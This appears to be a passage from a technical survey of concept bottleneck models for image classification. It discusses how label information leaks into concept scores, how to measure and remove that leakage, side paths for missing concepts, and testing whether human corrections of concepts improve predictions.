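The label information hidden in concept scores is the amount by which the scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows every true concept value. As in the earlier test for sufficiency, the estimate comes from comparing the log losses of two classifiers. The first gets only the true concept values, and the second also gets the concept scores, where the earlier test used the image. Both classifiers are first adjusted so that their confidence matches their accuracy.

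In tests on artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates mostly fell when the true leakage fell, and boosted decision trees (XGBoost) gave the steadiest results. Random forests often gave negative estimates, which occur when the classifier with more inputs does worse, although true mutual information is never negative. In a bottleneck trained on artificial data, the estimate fell as λ rose. The paper reports no tests on real images.

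The two measures can disagree completely. Because the scores are computed from the image, I(Y;Ĉ|C) can never exceed I(Y;X|C), so it is zero whenever the concept set is sufficient, as in the second shapes model above. It would also be zero for any bottleneck trained on CUB's majority-vote values, because these already identify the species, even if the "black wings" score encoded the species too. A developer can use Makonnen and colleagues' measure to check whether the model has label information that the true values lack. CTL measures whether each score stays within its own concept, which someone reading an explanation needs to know.

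One weakness of CTL is that it takes one concept at a time, so it misses information spread over several. Suppose the "hooked beak" score for B and C birds is 0.1 or 0.3 at random, and the "black wings" score is 0.97 or 0.99. For B birds, both scores are low or both are high, while for C birds one is low and the other high. Neither score alone helps to tell B from C, and the two scores are unrelated overall, so CTL and ICL are both zero. But the two scores together identify the species perfectly, and a label predictor with a hidden layer could use them.

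Errors in the recorded concept values can also make a score seem to leak label information when it does not. In the earlier example with careless crowdworkers, the recorded "white throat" values were wrong for a fifth of the B and C birds and carried 0.28 bits about which of the two species a bird belonged to. A concept predictor trained on these records may average out the errors and give every white throat a score of 0.8 and every other throat 0.2. The score would then carry one bit about the species. CTL would count the difference as leakage, although the score reflects only the colour of the throat.

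### A test procedure

Each test misses something, so a developer should run several. The easiest is to compare the bottleneck's label accuracy with the concept-only ceiling, both on held-out images. If the bottleneck does better, its label predictor must be using information missing from the recorded values. On individual crowdworkers' records, Saralajew and colleagues' bottleneck exceeded the estimated ceiling by about 20 points, though some of that gap may come from averaging out the crowdworkers' mistakes. A bottleneck that scores below its ceiling may also leak, because leaked information can make up for badly predicted concepts.

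The next test shuffles the concept annotations among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled annotations keep their frequencies and correlations but carry no information about the images they are attached to, so a model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* applies this test to several models on small photographs from 100 classes, where chance accuracy is 1%.

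The paper's own model assumes that each image belongs to a hidden group with typical combinations of concepts, and passes only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor. It scored 1.0% after shuffling, as did an ordinary bottleneck with binary concepts. A model that learns correlations between concepts scored 5.0%. The label-free bottleneck scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when its concept scores belonged to the right images, so its accuracy evidently doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

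The test is much less informative for binary models. After shuffling, a concept predictor can do no better than predict each concept's overall frequency for every image. The resulting yes-or-no values hardly vary between images, so they can carry little information about the label. With the real annotations, the values do vary, and their errors could carry label information. A result near chance therefore does not rule out hidden label information in the original model.

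The developer can also leave the model as it is and replace all its concept scores with the true values. If the label predictor uses only what the concepts mean, accuracy should rise or stay the same. In the Latent Class paper, accuracy rose for the three models that treat concepts as yes or no, and fell sharply for the label-free one. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found a similar drop on photographs of 25 bird species with crowdworkers' records for each image. In their only run of this test, the label-free bottleneck's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5%, while a bottleneck trained on the records improved from 39.6% to 70.6%.

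A fall in accuracy is strong evidence of leakage, but as Parisini and colleagues point out, a rise is only weak evidence that there is none. For example, the Latent Class model also trains its label predictor on the true values, so it should do well on them even if its own predictions leak label information. A rise is even less informative on CUB's majority-vote values, because they reveal the species.

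Skirzyński and colleagues add a control in which they replace the model's concept scores with its own answers, rounded to yes or no, instead of the true values. This changes none of the answers, so a label predictor that used only the presence or absence of each concept would give the same label. With concepts written by a language model, their label-free bottleneck lost 7.8 points of accuracy when it received its own answers, exactly as much as when it received the true ones. The loss therefore came from overwriting the scores rather than from the particular answers that replaced them. Some of it may not be due to leakage, since they represent "yes" and "no" in this model by very high and very low scores, which can themselves distort a weighted sum.

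Finally, the developer can compute the leakage measures to find which concepts are responsible. She could then look at images that share a concept value but get different scores.

### What the measures miss

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark in which they know exactly what the concept list leaves out. It consists of small drawings of two types of robot, "Glorp" and "Drent". A robot's type depends on its body parts, especially on whether its feet are pointy or flat. The feet come in ten shapes, but the training images contain only six, and one of the concept lists names just those six. In the test images, 40% of the robots have one of the other four shapes. For these robots, the correct answer to every foot concept on that list is "no", so the concept values don't show whether the feet are pointy.

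An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. After a simulated person corrected every concept, the standard bottleneck correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. When a concept for pointy feet replaced the six shapes, the figures were 93% and 91%.

They also computed Parisini and colleagues' measures for four kinds of model trained with the incomplete list:

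| Model | Task leakage (CTL) | Inter-concept leakage (ICL) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These numbers come from a single training run, so the small differences mean little. The energy-based bottleneck appears to have almost no label information hidden in its concept scores, but until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from an encoding of the whole image and does not use those scores. The measures can't detect label information that bypasses the concept scores. A developer who compared models by these numbers would therefore pick the one whose concepts explain its predictions least. She should first check that the label predictor has no input other than the scores. If it has one, changing the scores while keeping the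 image fixed will show how much they affect the prediction.

The opposite error is also possible, because a score may contain information that the label predictor does not use. The standard bottleneck in the table has a CTL above zero, but Skirzyński and colleagues fitted its label predictor to true concept values, so it never learned to use small differences between scores.

The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, is a clearer case. In the runs that were checked, a probe could use the numbers for the foot concepts to tell pointy from flat feet on the unfamiliar shapes with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the familiar shapes was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The numbers contained the information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could not use, and the model was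 much less accurate on the unfamiliar robots.

### Removing the hidden information

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 is the simplest remedy. In the three-species example, 0.1 and 0.3 both become 0, and accuracy returns to 70%. When the concepts are insufficient, removing leakage lowers accuracy because the model loses the information that the missing concepts would have provided.

When the concepts contain most of the information needed to predict the label, making them binary can reduce label accuracy only slightly. In the Latent Class paper's comparison of jointly trained bottlenecks, binary concepts lowered label accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on the bird images with voted concept values, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on photographs from 100 classes.

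Rounding also removes real uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the label is "no" exactly when the concept cannot be determined. A model with rounded scores was 52% accurate, little better than guessing. They then used a technique based on Monte Carlo dropout, in which they repeatedly switched off random neurons, rounded each prediction and averaged the results. The average is close to 0.5 only when the concept is in doubt. Accuracy rose to 95% on this dataset and correctly stayed at 50% on the four-cluster data.

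They describe these averages as free of leaked information, but by Parisini and colleagues' definition the averages leak heavily, because the true concept value in this dataset carries almost no information about the label. The disagreement is about what a concept score should mean. If it should express how sure the model is, a label predictor may reasonably use that. But if it should express whether the concept is present, the label predictor is using other information, namely how hard the image is to judge.

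Binary concept values do not rule out leakage in a jointly trained model, which can still encode the species in its concept errors. In the three-species example, the model could predict "no" for "black wings" on every C bird and classify all 100 birds correctly. This kind of leakage is detectable, though, because concept accuracy would fall from 100% to 85%.

Independent training avoids this problem because the label predictor learns from identical records for B and C, so its training does not lead it to give a score of 0.3 a different meaning from 0.1. Margeloiu and colleagues recommended combining independent training with binary concepts, and Parisini and colleagues treat that combination as free of leakage.

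The drawback is that the label predictor never learns to allow for the concept predictor's usual mistakes. Accuracy can fall substantially when the concept list is short, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment with 22 bird concepts. Sequential training is no substitute, since the concept scores in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment still leaked label information when trained this way.

A developer who wants to keep joint training can raise λ, but Parisini and colleagues found that this reduces leakage without eliminating it. Above a λ of about 10, label accuracy fell or leakage rose again. Minimum leakage was higher for models that pass on logits than for those that pass on probabilities, because logits can carry more extra information.

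*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a minimality penalty to the training loss, which discourages each concept's representation from carrying information about the image beyond the concept's own value. In the notation used here, the penalty pushes I(Ĉᵢ;X|Cᵢ) towards zero. B and C birds both have straight beaks, so the penalty pulls their "hooked beak" scores together, while the label loss pulls them apart.

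A lightly weighted penalty leaves some leakage, while a heavily weighted one lowers accuracy in the example to 70%, the same as with binary concepts. A heavy penalty also discourages the model from scoring a hooked beak lower in a blurred photograph than in a sharp one, so it removes legitimate uncertainty as well. The penalty also requires true concept values for the training images, so it can't be used for most models built without annotations.

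None of these remedies can raise the maximum accuracy achievable from the true concept values, which Parisini and colleagues advise developers to estimate before building a bottleneck. If even the most flexible label predictor is too inaccurate on those values and no further annotated concepts are available, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based approach with that dataset. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* considers well-controlled task leakage useful when the concepts are insufficient, but inter-concept leakage always undesirable.

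Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a clue before removing it. If a label predictor does much better with the scores than with binary values, the concept list may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and experts can look for what else the scores encode. In the three-species example, a developer could show a birdwatcher birds that scored 0.1 for "hooked beak" next to birds that scored 0.3. The birdwatcher would see that all the beaks are straight and that only the birds that scored 0.1 have white throats.

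## Adding a path for information the concepts lack

When a concept list is insufficient, removing leakage limits the model to the accuracy that the concepts alone allow, which is 70% in the three-species example. A developer can exceed this limit by giving the label predictor a second input, computed from the image, for whatever the concepts leave out. If this input is a number that is high for white throats and low for others, the model can separate species B from species C without encoding the difference in the "hooked beak" score.

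The prediction then becomes ŷ = f(ĉ, r), where ĉ contains the concept scores and r is the output of the side path. Nobody has annotated r, so usually only the label loss determines what it encodes. It may encode the bird's throat, the forest in the background or the species itself.

### Unnamed units beside the concepts

The simplest design, called a hybrid model, adds unnamed units to the concept layer. With 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units, f receives 522 numbers. A person can interpret the 22 concept scores and, if f is a weighted sum, their weights, but not the other 500 numbers. The developer has to train the whole model jointly because there are no annotations for training the unnamed units separately.

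Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on their artificial task, in which the label depends on three concepts and the model has annotations for only two. They added one unnamed unit, hoping it would learn the third concept. Over repeated training runs, the unit predicted that concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and they concluded that the unit did not reliably learn it.

An AUC near 0, however, is as informative as one near 1, because the unit's output then falls when the concept is present. If ±0.4 is a standard deviation, the AUC in a typical run was about 0.4 away from 0.5, so the unit usually did encode the missing concept, though often with the sign reversed. The other findings are stronger evidence against the design. The unnamed unit sometimes also carried information about the two listed concepts, and the scores for those concepts still leaked. Giving label information its own unit therefore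 does not keep it out of the concept scores. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) have proposed three ways to reduce this leakage.

Hybrid models may also ignore their concepts. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested hybrid models on photographs of birds and of celebrities, replacing the models' concept scores with the true values. Label accuracy hardly changed, so the label predictors had evidently learned to rely on the unnamed units.

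### A residual fitted after the concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this competition by training the side path last. They first fit the label predictor to the concept scores s of their post-hoc bottleneck and freeze it. Then they fit a second weighted sum, the residual r(z), to the backbone's whole embedding z, so that the label scores become

f(s) + r(z).

The weights on the concepts do not change, and a user can drop r(z) to see which label the model predicts from the concepts alone. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly or, for skin lesions, how often the model ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

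| Images | Concepts alone | With residual | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Skin lesions, first collection | 94.7 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 73.6 | 80.1 | 82.1 |

The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it would do so with almost any concepts. On CIFAR-100, the backbone's own result comes from a weighted sum of the embedding, w · z, and the concept part is another weighted sum of it, v · z. The residual only has to learn (w − v) · z for the total to equal w · z, even if the concepts are unrelated to the images.

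Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual changes the label mostly when the concept part's prediction is uncertain, and that the changes correct its mistakes. This is reassuring about accuracy, but less so about explanation. On CIFAR-100, the residual raises accuracy by 16 points, so it must change the label of at least 16% of the pictures. For those pictures, the readable concept part alone would predict a different label from the one the model gives.

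Correcting a concept changes f(s) but not r(z), so it shifts the label scores by the same amount as it would without the residual. In line with this, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that adding a residual raised accuracy slightly and did not significantly change how steeply accuracy rose as concepts were corrected.

### A vector for each concept

A concept embedding model has no separate side path. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead replace each concept's single score with a vector, a list of m numbers. For every image and every concept i, the network computes one vector for "present", ĉᵢ⁺, and another for "absent", ĉᵢ⁻. From this pair it computes the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and then it mixes them:

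ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. In one bird model, with 28 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, that is 448 numbers, while a person sees only the 28 concept probabilities.

To correct a concept, she sets p̂ᵢ to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. The researchers train the whole model jointly on a label loss and a concept loss. A quarter of the time, they replace each p̂ᵢ with the true value so that the label predictor learns to handle corrections.

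Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry information that the probability does not. Suppose the "absent" vector for "hooked beak" is a single number, 1 for birds of species B and −1 for birds of species C. Even if the probability of a hooked beak is exactly 0 for both species, the label predictor can still tell them apart. Rounding the probabilities removes the hidden information from an ordinary bottleneck but changes nothing here. A correction doesn't help either, since a birdwatcher who confirms that the beak is straight selects the same "absent" vector, with its 1 or −1.

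This extra capacity improves accuracy when concepts are missing. In one of the artificial tasks, the model must decide whether two random arrows point in the same direction, but the two concepts record only whether each arrow agrees with its own reference arrow. Embedding and hybrid models were up to 45 percentage points more accurate on this task than models with one number per concept. On celebrity photographs with 256 classes and only six concepts, the embedding model beat an ordinary network trained without concepts by about five points.

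The concept loss requires only that each concept's probability be computable from its vectors, so the vectors can also contain other information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue instead that all the information in their model flows through concepts, because the loss supervises the whole vector. But the extra information is visible in the paper's own pictures, where the vectors for "white wings" formed smaller clusters among birds with white wings, and a bird's nearest neighbours were often of the same species.

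In another test, the researchers trained models on a quarter of the bird concepts and used the resulting vectors to predict the rest. The embedding model reached 94.3% accuracy and a hybrid model 91.8%. They take this as a sign that the embeddings are more interpretable, but because they used the majority-vote values, it could equally mean that the embeddings encode the species better.

### Binary concepts with a binary side path

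Havasi and colleagues keep the concepts as strict yes-or-no values and add a side path of yes-or-no units, 100 of them for the birds. They train the model by maximising

log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c, r)],

where E averages over values of r drawn from the probabilities that the network computes from the image. The first term trains the concept predictor. In the second, the label predictor receives the true concept values c together with the side path's r. Since the concepts are always correct during training, the label predictor has a good reason to use them, which it lacks in a jointly trained hybrid model. Drawing yes-or-no values interrupts the usual way of computing gradients, so the researchers estimate the gradient from samples, making the values of r that led to the right label more likely.

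Each concept is either yes or no, so a person can read it directly, and no information can be hidden in a difference such as 0.1 versus 0.3. But the binary form does not seriously limit the side path, because eight yes-or-no units are enough to give each of the 200 species its own code, and this model has 100.

Binary bottlenecks had been less accurate partly because concepts were missing and partly because most concept predictors estimate each concept separately, so their yes-or-no outputs can include impossible combinations, such as fur and scales on the same animal. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. With the full list of 112 bird concepts and no side path, this raised label accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7% and the share of birds with every concept predicted correctly from 68.0% to 81.4%.

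When they then trained on only some of the concept groups, the side path made the model as accurate as a jointly trained bottleneck, which could leak. They could also switch the path off by having a small extra network guess r from the concept values alone. The label predictor then uses this guess in place of the r computed from the image. In this mode, the model was about as accurate as one built without a side path.

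### Measuring how much a model relies on the side path

Most measures of reliance work by switching the path off. Havasi and colleagues do this to estimate their version of a completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), the share of the available label information that the concepts contain. In the three-species example, the concepts carry 0.97 of the 1.57 bits, so the score is 0.62. On the birds, the score rose as they added concept groups, reaching 1 before the label accuracy obtainable from the true concept values peaked. They explain that some concepts reveal the species but are not visible in the photograph, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Majority-vote concept values supply plenty of such information.

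The completeness score measures the concept list rather than the model's use of it. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a linear label predictor that has a sufficient concept list but puts all its weight on one unnamed unit. The score is 1 because the unit contains no information that the concepts lack, but a reader can't learn from the weights which concepts mattered.

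They propose to count how often the label stays the same when r no longer depends on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is

SIS = the share of images for which f(ĉ, r) and f(ĉ, r̄) give the same label,

where r̄ is a fixed replacement, such as the average of r over the training images. By the bound they use, 1,000 test images are enough to estimate the score to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

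Suppose a model recognises all three species with the help of a throat unit, and labels every straight-beaked bird B when the unit is fixed at its average. The labels with and without the unit fixed agree for the 40 birds of species A and the 30 of species B, so the score is 70%. But the agreement on the B birds is luck, because the concepts give no more reason to choose B than C. The score can be much more misleading when one label dominates. If 95% of the images share a label, a model that ignores its concepts could give that label whenever its side path is off and still score 95%.

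Debot and Marra tested several designs on celebrity photographs and on pairs of handwritten digits. In the digit task, the concepts are the two digits and the label is their sum, so the concepts are enough to determine the label. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both datasets, even when their label predictor was flexible enough to add the digits without the side path. Training for accuracy alone therefore doesn't restrict the side path to information the concepts lack.

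The remedy is a penalty on the difference between the label probabilities with and without the side path. With this penalty, flexible label predictors added the digits accurately and hardly used the side path. On the faces, the accuracy of a linear model for the label "young" fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the model's largest weights belonged to unnamed units without the penalty, and to concepts such as "grey hair" with it. Two other ways of encouraging a model to use its concepts, including switching the side path off at random during training, raised the score less.

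The comparison somewhat favours the penalised models, because they learned their replacement r̄ during training. The other models were given an average of r that their label predictors might never have received as input, which could explain part of their low scores.

A low score also doesn't mean that concepts are missing. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts are sufficient, but no weighted sum of them gives the label. If the side path supplies two units, "first without second" and "second without first", a linear label predictor only has to add them. Similarly, linear models in the digit task were accurate when they depended on the side path and inaccurate when they didn't. A developer who chooses a linear label predictor because it is readable may therefore end up with a model that relies more on unreadable input.

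Sometimes the side path itself looks readable. In one design that Debot and Marra examined, a neural network chooses which of a set of logical rules to use to predict each image's label. A user sees a short rule and the concepts that satisfy it, but not why the network chose that rule. If the network chose a rule that always gives "yes", the concepts would have no effect on the label.

### The case for benign leakage

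Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), the first author of the concept embedding paper, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. He reasons that insufficient concept lists are normal and that user studies suggest people value accuracy over interpretability. To be accurate with such a list, a model must get the missing label information, I(Y;X|C), from somewhere other than the true concept values. He counts side paths as a form of leakage and asks when leakage is harmless.

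His answer has two conditions. He splits each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when a person corrects the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ, which doesn't. R stands for all the remainders together, Ĉ₋ᵢ for the representations of the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for their true values.

Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ).

The first condition requires the remainder to contain all the label information that the concepts lack, which is 0.6 bits in the three-species example. The second requires each concept's own part to contribute as much to the label as the true concept would. This condition rules out a side path that encodes the species, because the beak would then contribute nothing further.

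Taken literally, this condition also rules out some natural side paths. "Hooked beak" contributes 0.97 bits about the species. Suppose the remainder encodes "white throat", and only species B has one. Once the throat is known, the beak only helps separate A from C, and it contributes 0.69 bits. The other 0.28 bits are information the throat already gives about the beak. Missing concepts will often be correlated with listed ones, so a developer shouldn't expect the two sides to match closely.

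To get a model to meet the conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

Here g(x | C := c) is the model's representation of the image after every concept is set to its true value, with the remainder left as the image produced it. L_int is therefore the label error that remains after every concept has been corrected. In a bottleneck without a side path, it is the label loss of independent training. The second term in Havasi and colleagues' objective has much the same purpose, which may explain why their model kept responding to corrections while ordinary hybrid models did not. Adding L_int to a concept embedding model increased training time by about 10%.

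He proves that minimising L_int leads to sufficiency. If f is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The data fix H(Y|C), so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), the label information in the remainder.

This does not guarantee localisation, because H(Y|C,R) would also be zero if the unnamed units encoded the species outright, even if f gave the concepts no weight. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid that solution because networks tend to learn simple solutions first. When training supplies the correct beak value, using it should be easier than learning to recognise the beak through the unnamed units.

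He supports this with an ordinary network trained without any concept loss. He picked 22 neurons near its output and overwrote them with the true concept values whenever he computed L_int. After training, overwriting the same neurons on new photographs made the network more accurate. Even when they weren't overwritten, the neurons predicted the concepts with an average AUC of about 0.81. This is good evidence for the tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will show it.

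### What the 22-concept experiment supports

The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random, for 22 concepts in total. The hybrid model with 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int, identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for the independent bottleneck. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid model was also more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected, so the unnamed units must supply label information that the 22 concepts lack.

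Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the hybrid model uses its concepts in the same way as the independent model. Both label predictors are weighted sums, so for each species he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 entries. Lists from two independent bottlenecks trained in different runs shared 4.45, while those from the independent model and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01. The pattern was similar for lists of other lengths. He concluded that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the hybrid should too.

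The rise from 2.01 to 4.31 shows that L_int moved the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts. It does not show how much the unnamed units contribute to a prediction, because there are 500 of them and their small weights can add up. Suppose a species has five concepts, all present, each with a weight of 2, and each of the 500 units has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.1. The concepts then contribute 10 to the score and the unnamed units contribute 50. The top-five lists could match perfectly even though five sixths of the score came from unnamed units. A unit's contribution also depends on its activation, which, unlike a concept score, need not stay between 0 and 1.

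A more direct test would replace the 500 units' values with their averages and count how many labels change, as Debot and Marra do. Given the accuracy figures, many probably would. Debot and Marra also warn that a model can respond well to corrections while its side path still carries much of the label information, so the response to corrections can't show how much the model relies on the 500 units either.

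The preference for simple solutions may also fail when there are few training images. For a dataset with 717 kinds of scene and about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga did not rely on L_int alone. He also switched off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training, to stop them from memorising the images and to push the label predictor towards the concepts.

### Letting a correction reach the side path

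In a hybrid model, correcting a concept does not change the unnamed units, even when the correction makes their values implausible. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a hooked beak and a birdwatcher corrects this to a straight beak. A white throat is now more likely, since half of the straight-beaked birds have one and none of the hooked-beaked birds do, but the unnamed unit for the throat keeps its old value.

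Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the concept logits and the side path's logits with one joint normal distribution, whose means and covariances the network computes from the image. When a person corrects a concept, each side-path logit moves by

(covariance with the concept ÷ variance of the concept) × change in the concept's logit.

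If the covariance is −0.5 and the variance is 1, correcting "hooked beak" from 2 to −2 raises the logit of the throat unit by 2. When a person corrects several concepts at once, matrices replace the single numbers. The training loss includes a form of L_int in which the model updates the side path before predicting the label.

Marcou and colleagues tested the design on the birds with 22 concepts and on 50 kinds of animal with 9 of the usual 85 concepts. They report that it was more accurate than competing concept-based models and that corrections still worked. They want the side path to depend partly on the concepts, because otherwise correcting a concept could not change it. Strict localisation would rule out a throat unit that is informative about beaks. The update depends on the learned covariances, so it may mislead when throats and beaks are related differently than in the training photographs.

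### Whether a partial explanation is enough

Critics of leakage object that a user who reads the concept scores can no longer reconstruct the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is a problem with insufficient concept lists in general, since a leak-free model with missing concepts also explains only part of the task. Such a model makes many more mistakes, and he struggles to see why anyone would choose it.

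The reply confuses explaining the task with explaining the model's decision. For a bird of species C, a leak-free bottleneck with the original two concepts gives B and C a probability of 50% each. The concepts fully explain this output, though they explain little about the species, and the user can see that they don't distinguish B from C. The hybrid model correctly answers "C", but the concepts it displays, a straight beak and black wings, fit B just as well, so the user cannot check why it chose C over B.

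Which of these is better depends on the use. Someone sorting thousands of holiday photographs will want the accurate model. A doctor who has to justify a treatment may prefer to learn that the recorded findings leave two options open, because she can then order another test. The side path may also respond to irrelevant features, such as the background. Koh and colleagues' concepts were protected from this because they occurred against many backgrounds, but an unnamed unit trained on the label lacks that protection. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

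Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, separate explained from unexplained predictions, so users always know which kind they have. Their concept predictor also predicts the label directly from the image. If its highest concept probability is below 0.75, a switch bypasses the concepts, and the model gives the direct label without an explanation. But they designed the switch for training sets in which many concept annotations are missing, and it responds to low confidence in the listed concepts rather than to concepts missing from the list. A bird of species C with unmistakably black wings would exceed the threshold, and the model would have to guess between B and C.

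If a model's side path can be switched off, the developer can give users a better warning by showing the label probabilities from the concepts alone next to the full model's answer. For each of the 60 straight-beaked birds, the concept-only probabilities would be split evenly between B and C, so the user would know that the final choice came from the side path.

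## Testing whether correcting concepts improves predictions

A radiologist who corrects a concept expects the predicted grade to improve, or at least not to get worse. A developer can check this before release by simulating corrections on held-out images with concept annotations. She measures label accuracy with the model's own concept scores. Then she replaces one score per image with the annotated value, recomputes the labels, and repeats this until she has replaced every score. Plotting label accuracy against the number of corrected concepts gives an intervention curve.

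The curve depends on which concepts she corrects first, so she should repeat the test in different orders. With 50 concepts there are more than a quadrillion possible sets of corrected concepts, so she can try only a sample.

A researcher should also count the correct predictions that each correction makes wrong. If a correction fixes 8 labels out of 100 and breaks 3, the accuracy curve rises by five points but doesn't show the three new errors.

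### Reading the curve

The left end of the curve is the model's accuracy without help, and the right end is its accuracy when every concept value is correct. If the model has no side path, the right end cannot lie above the concept-only ceiling. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that the right end differed greatly between two image collections. On the bird photographs, correcting all the concepts reduced the label error to zero, as expected when the majority-vote values identify the species. On photographs of skin lesions with 22 concepts, the error was still about 29%, compared with 50% for guessing between benign and malignant.

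They also hid some of the concepts in artificial data. With half hidden, the error was still about 13% after every remaining concept was given its true value, compared with zero when none were hidden. A curve that levels off early may therefore mean that the concepts don't suffice, although a poor label predictor can have the same effect.

When Shin and colleagues corrected concepts with the crowdworkers' records for individual bird photographs instead of the voted values, the corrections raised the error. This is probably because species can be predicted from these records with only limited accuracy. A bottleneck can be more accurate than the records allow, as Saralajew and colleagues' was, and replacing its scores with the records then discards useful information. Corrections from such records did help Skirzyński and colleagues' bottleneck, which had only 25 species to tell apart.

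A side path can make a model with fully corrected concepts more accurate than the concepts alone would allow. Marcou and colleagues found that a linear classifier given the true values of 22 bird concepts was 84.9% accurate. Their own model, which has a side path, was 68.2% accurate before any corrections and more than 90% accurate once all 22 concepts were correct, so the side path must have supplied some of the information missing from the concepts.

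A side path can also flatten the curve. When Marcou and colleagues gave the model 500 side-path units and trained it without L_int (the label loss after full correction), correcting concepts hardly changed its accuracy. This version predicted the concepts about as well as the others, so its label predictor must have made little use of them. With L_int, the curve rose about as steeply with 500 units as with 20.

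### Choosing which concept to ask about

A birdwatcher will not answer 112 questions about one photograph, so the steepness of the curve at its left end matters most. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next question. The simplest alternative to a random choice is to ask about the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Another is to ask about the concept whose answer should change the label probabilities most, which they measure by

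(1 − p̂) D(ŷ₀‖ŷ) + p̂ D(ŷ₁‖ŷ).

Here p̂ is the concept's predicted probability and ŷ is the current list of label probabilities. ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the lists the model would produce after the answers "no" and "yes". D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list is from another.

The two rules can select different concepts. Suppose that in a dim photograph from the three-species collection the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.5 and "hooked beak" 0.2. The uncertainty rule selects the wings, although all the birds have black wings and checking them cannot help identify the species. The expected-change rule selects the beak, provided the label predictor has learned to ignore the wings.

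On the bird photographs, halving the label error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with the uncertainty rule. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 percentage points in random order and by more than 16 with the uncertainty rule. The advantage was smaller when one answer covered a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colours. Halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 with the uncertainty rule.

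On the skin lesions, the expected-change rule did best, but it beat random questions by a smaller margin. It runs the label predictor 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the birds. By Shin and colleagues' timings, that takes about 7 milliseconds, while a person needs about 0.7 seconds to annotate one concept. The computing time is negligible here, but the rule tended to start with concepts that take people longer to judge.

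Correcting the concept with the largest error first worked best. This requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows that the practical rules could be improved. The uncertainty rule did worse than the others on very noisy artificial data, probably because the concept predictor's confidence no longer indicated where its mistakes were.

### Passing a correction on to related concepts

In an ordinary bottleneck, telling the model that a bird is mainly yellow doesn't change its score for "yellow crown". *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) uses the joint normal distribution that Marcou and colleagues later extended to side paths, so correcting one concept also changes the logits of all correlated concepts.

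With Koh and colleagues' percentiles, confirming a "yes" that the model already predicts confidently can lower the concept's logit, which would also lower the logits of all positively correlated concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit in the direction of the answer, as far as the edge of a 99% confidence region.

For a single concept, the edge is about 2.58 standard deviations away. Suppose "yellow crown" has a logit of −0.5 (a probability of 38%), its correlation with "mainly yellow" is 0.8, and both standard deviations are 1. Answering "yes" to "mainly yellow" then raises the logit of "yellow crown" by 0.8 × 2.58, or about 2.1, and its probability to 83%.

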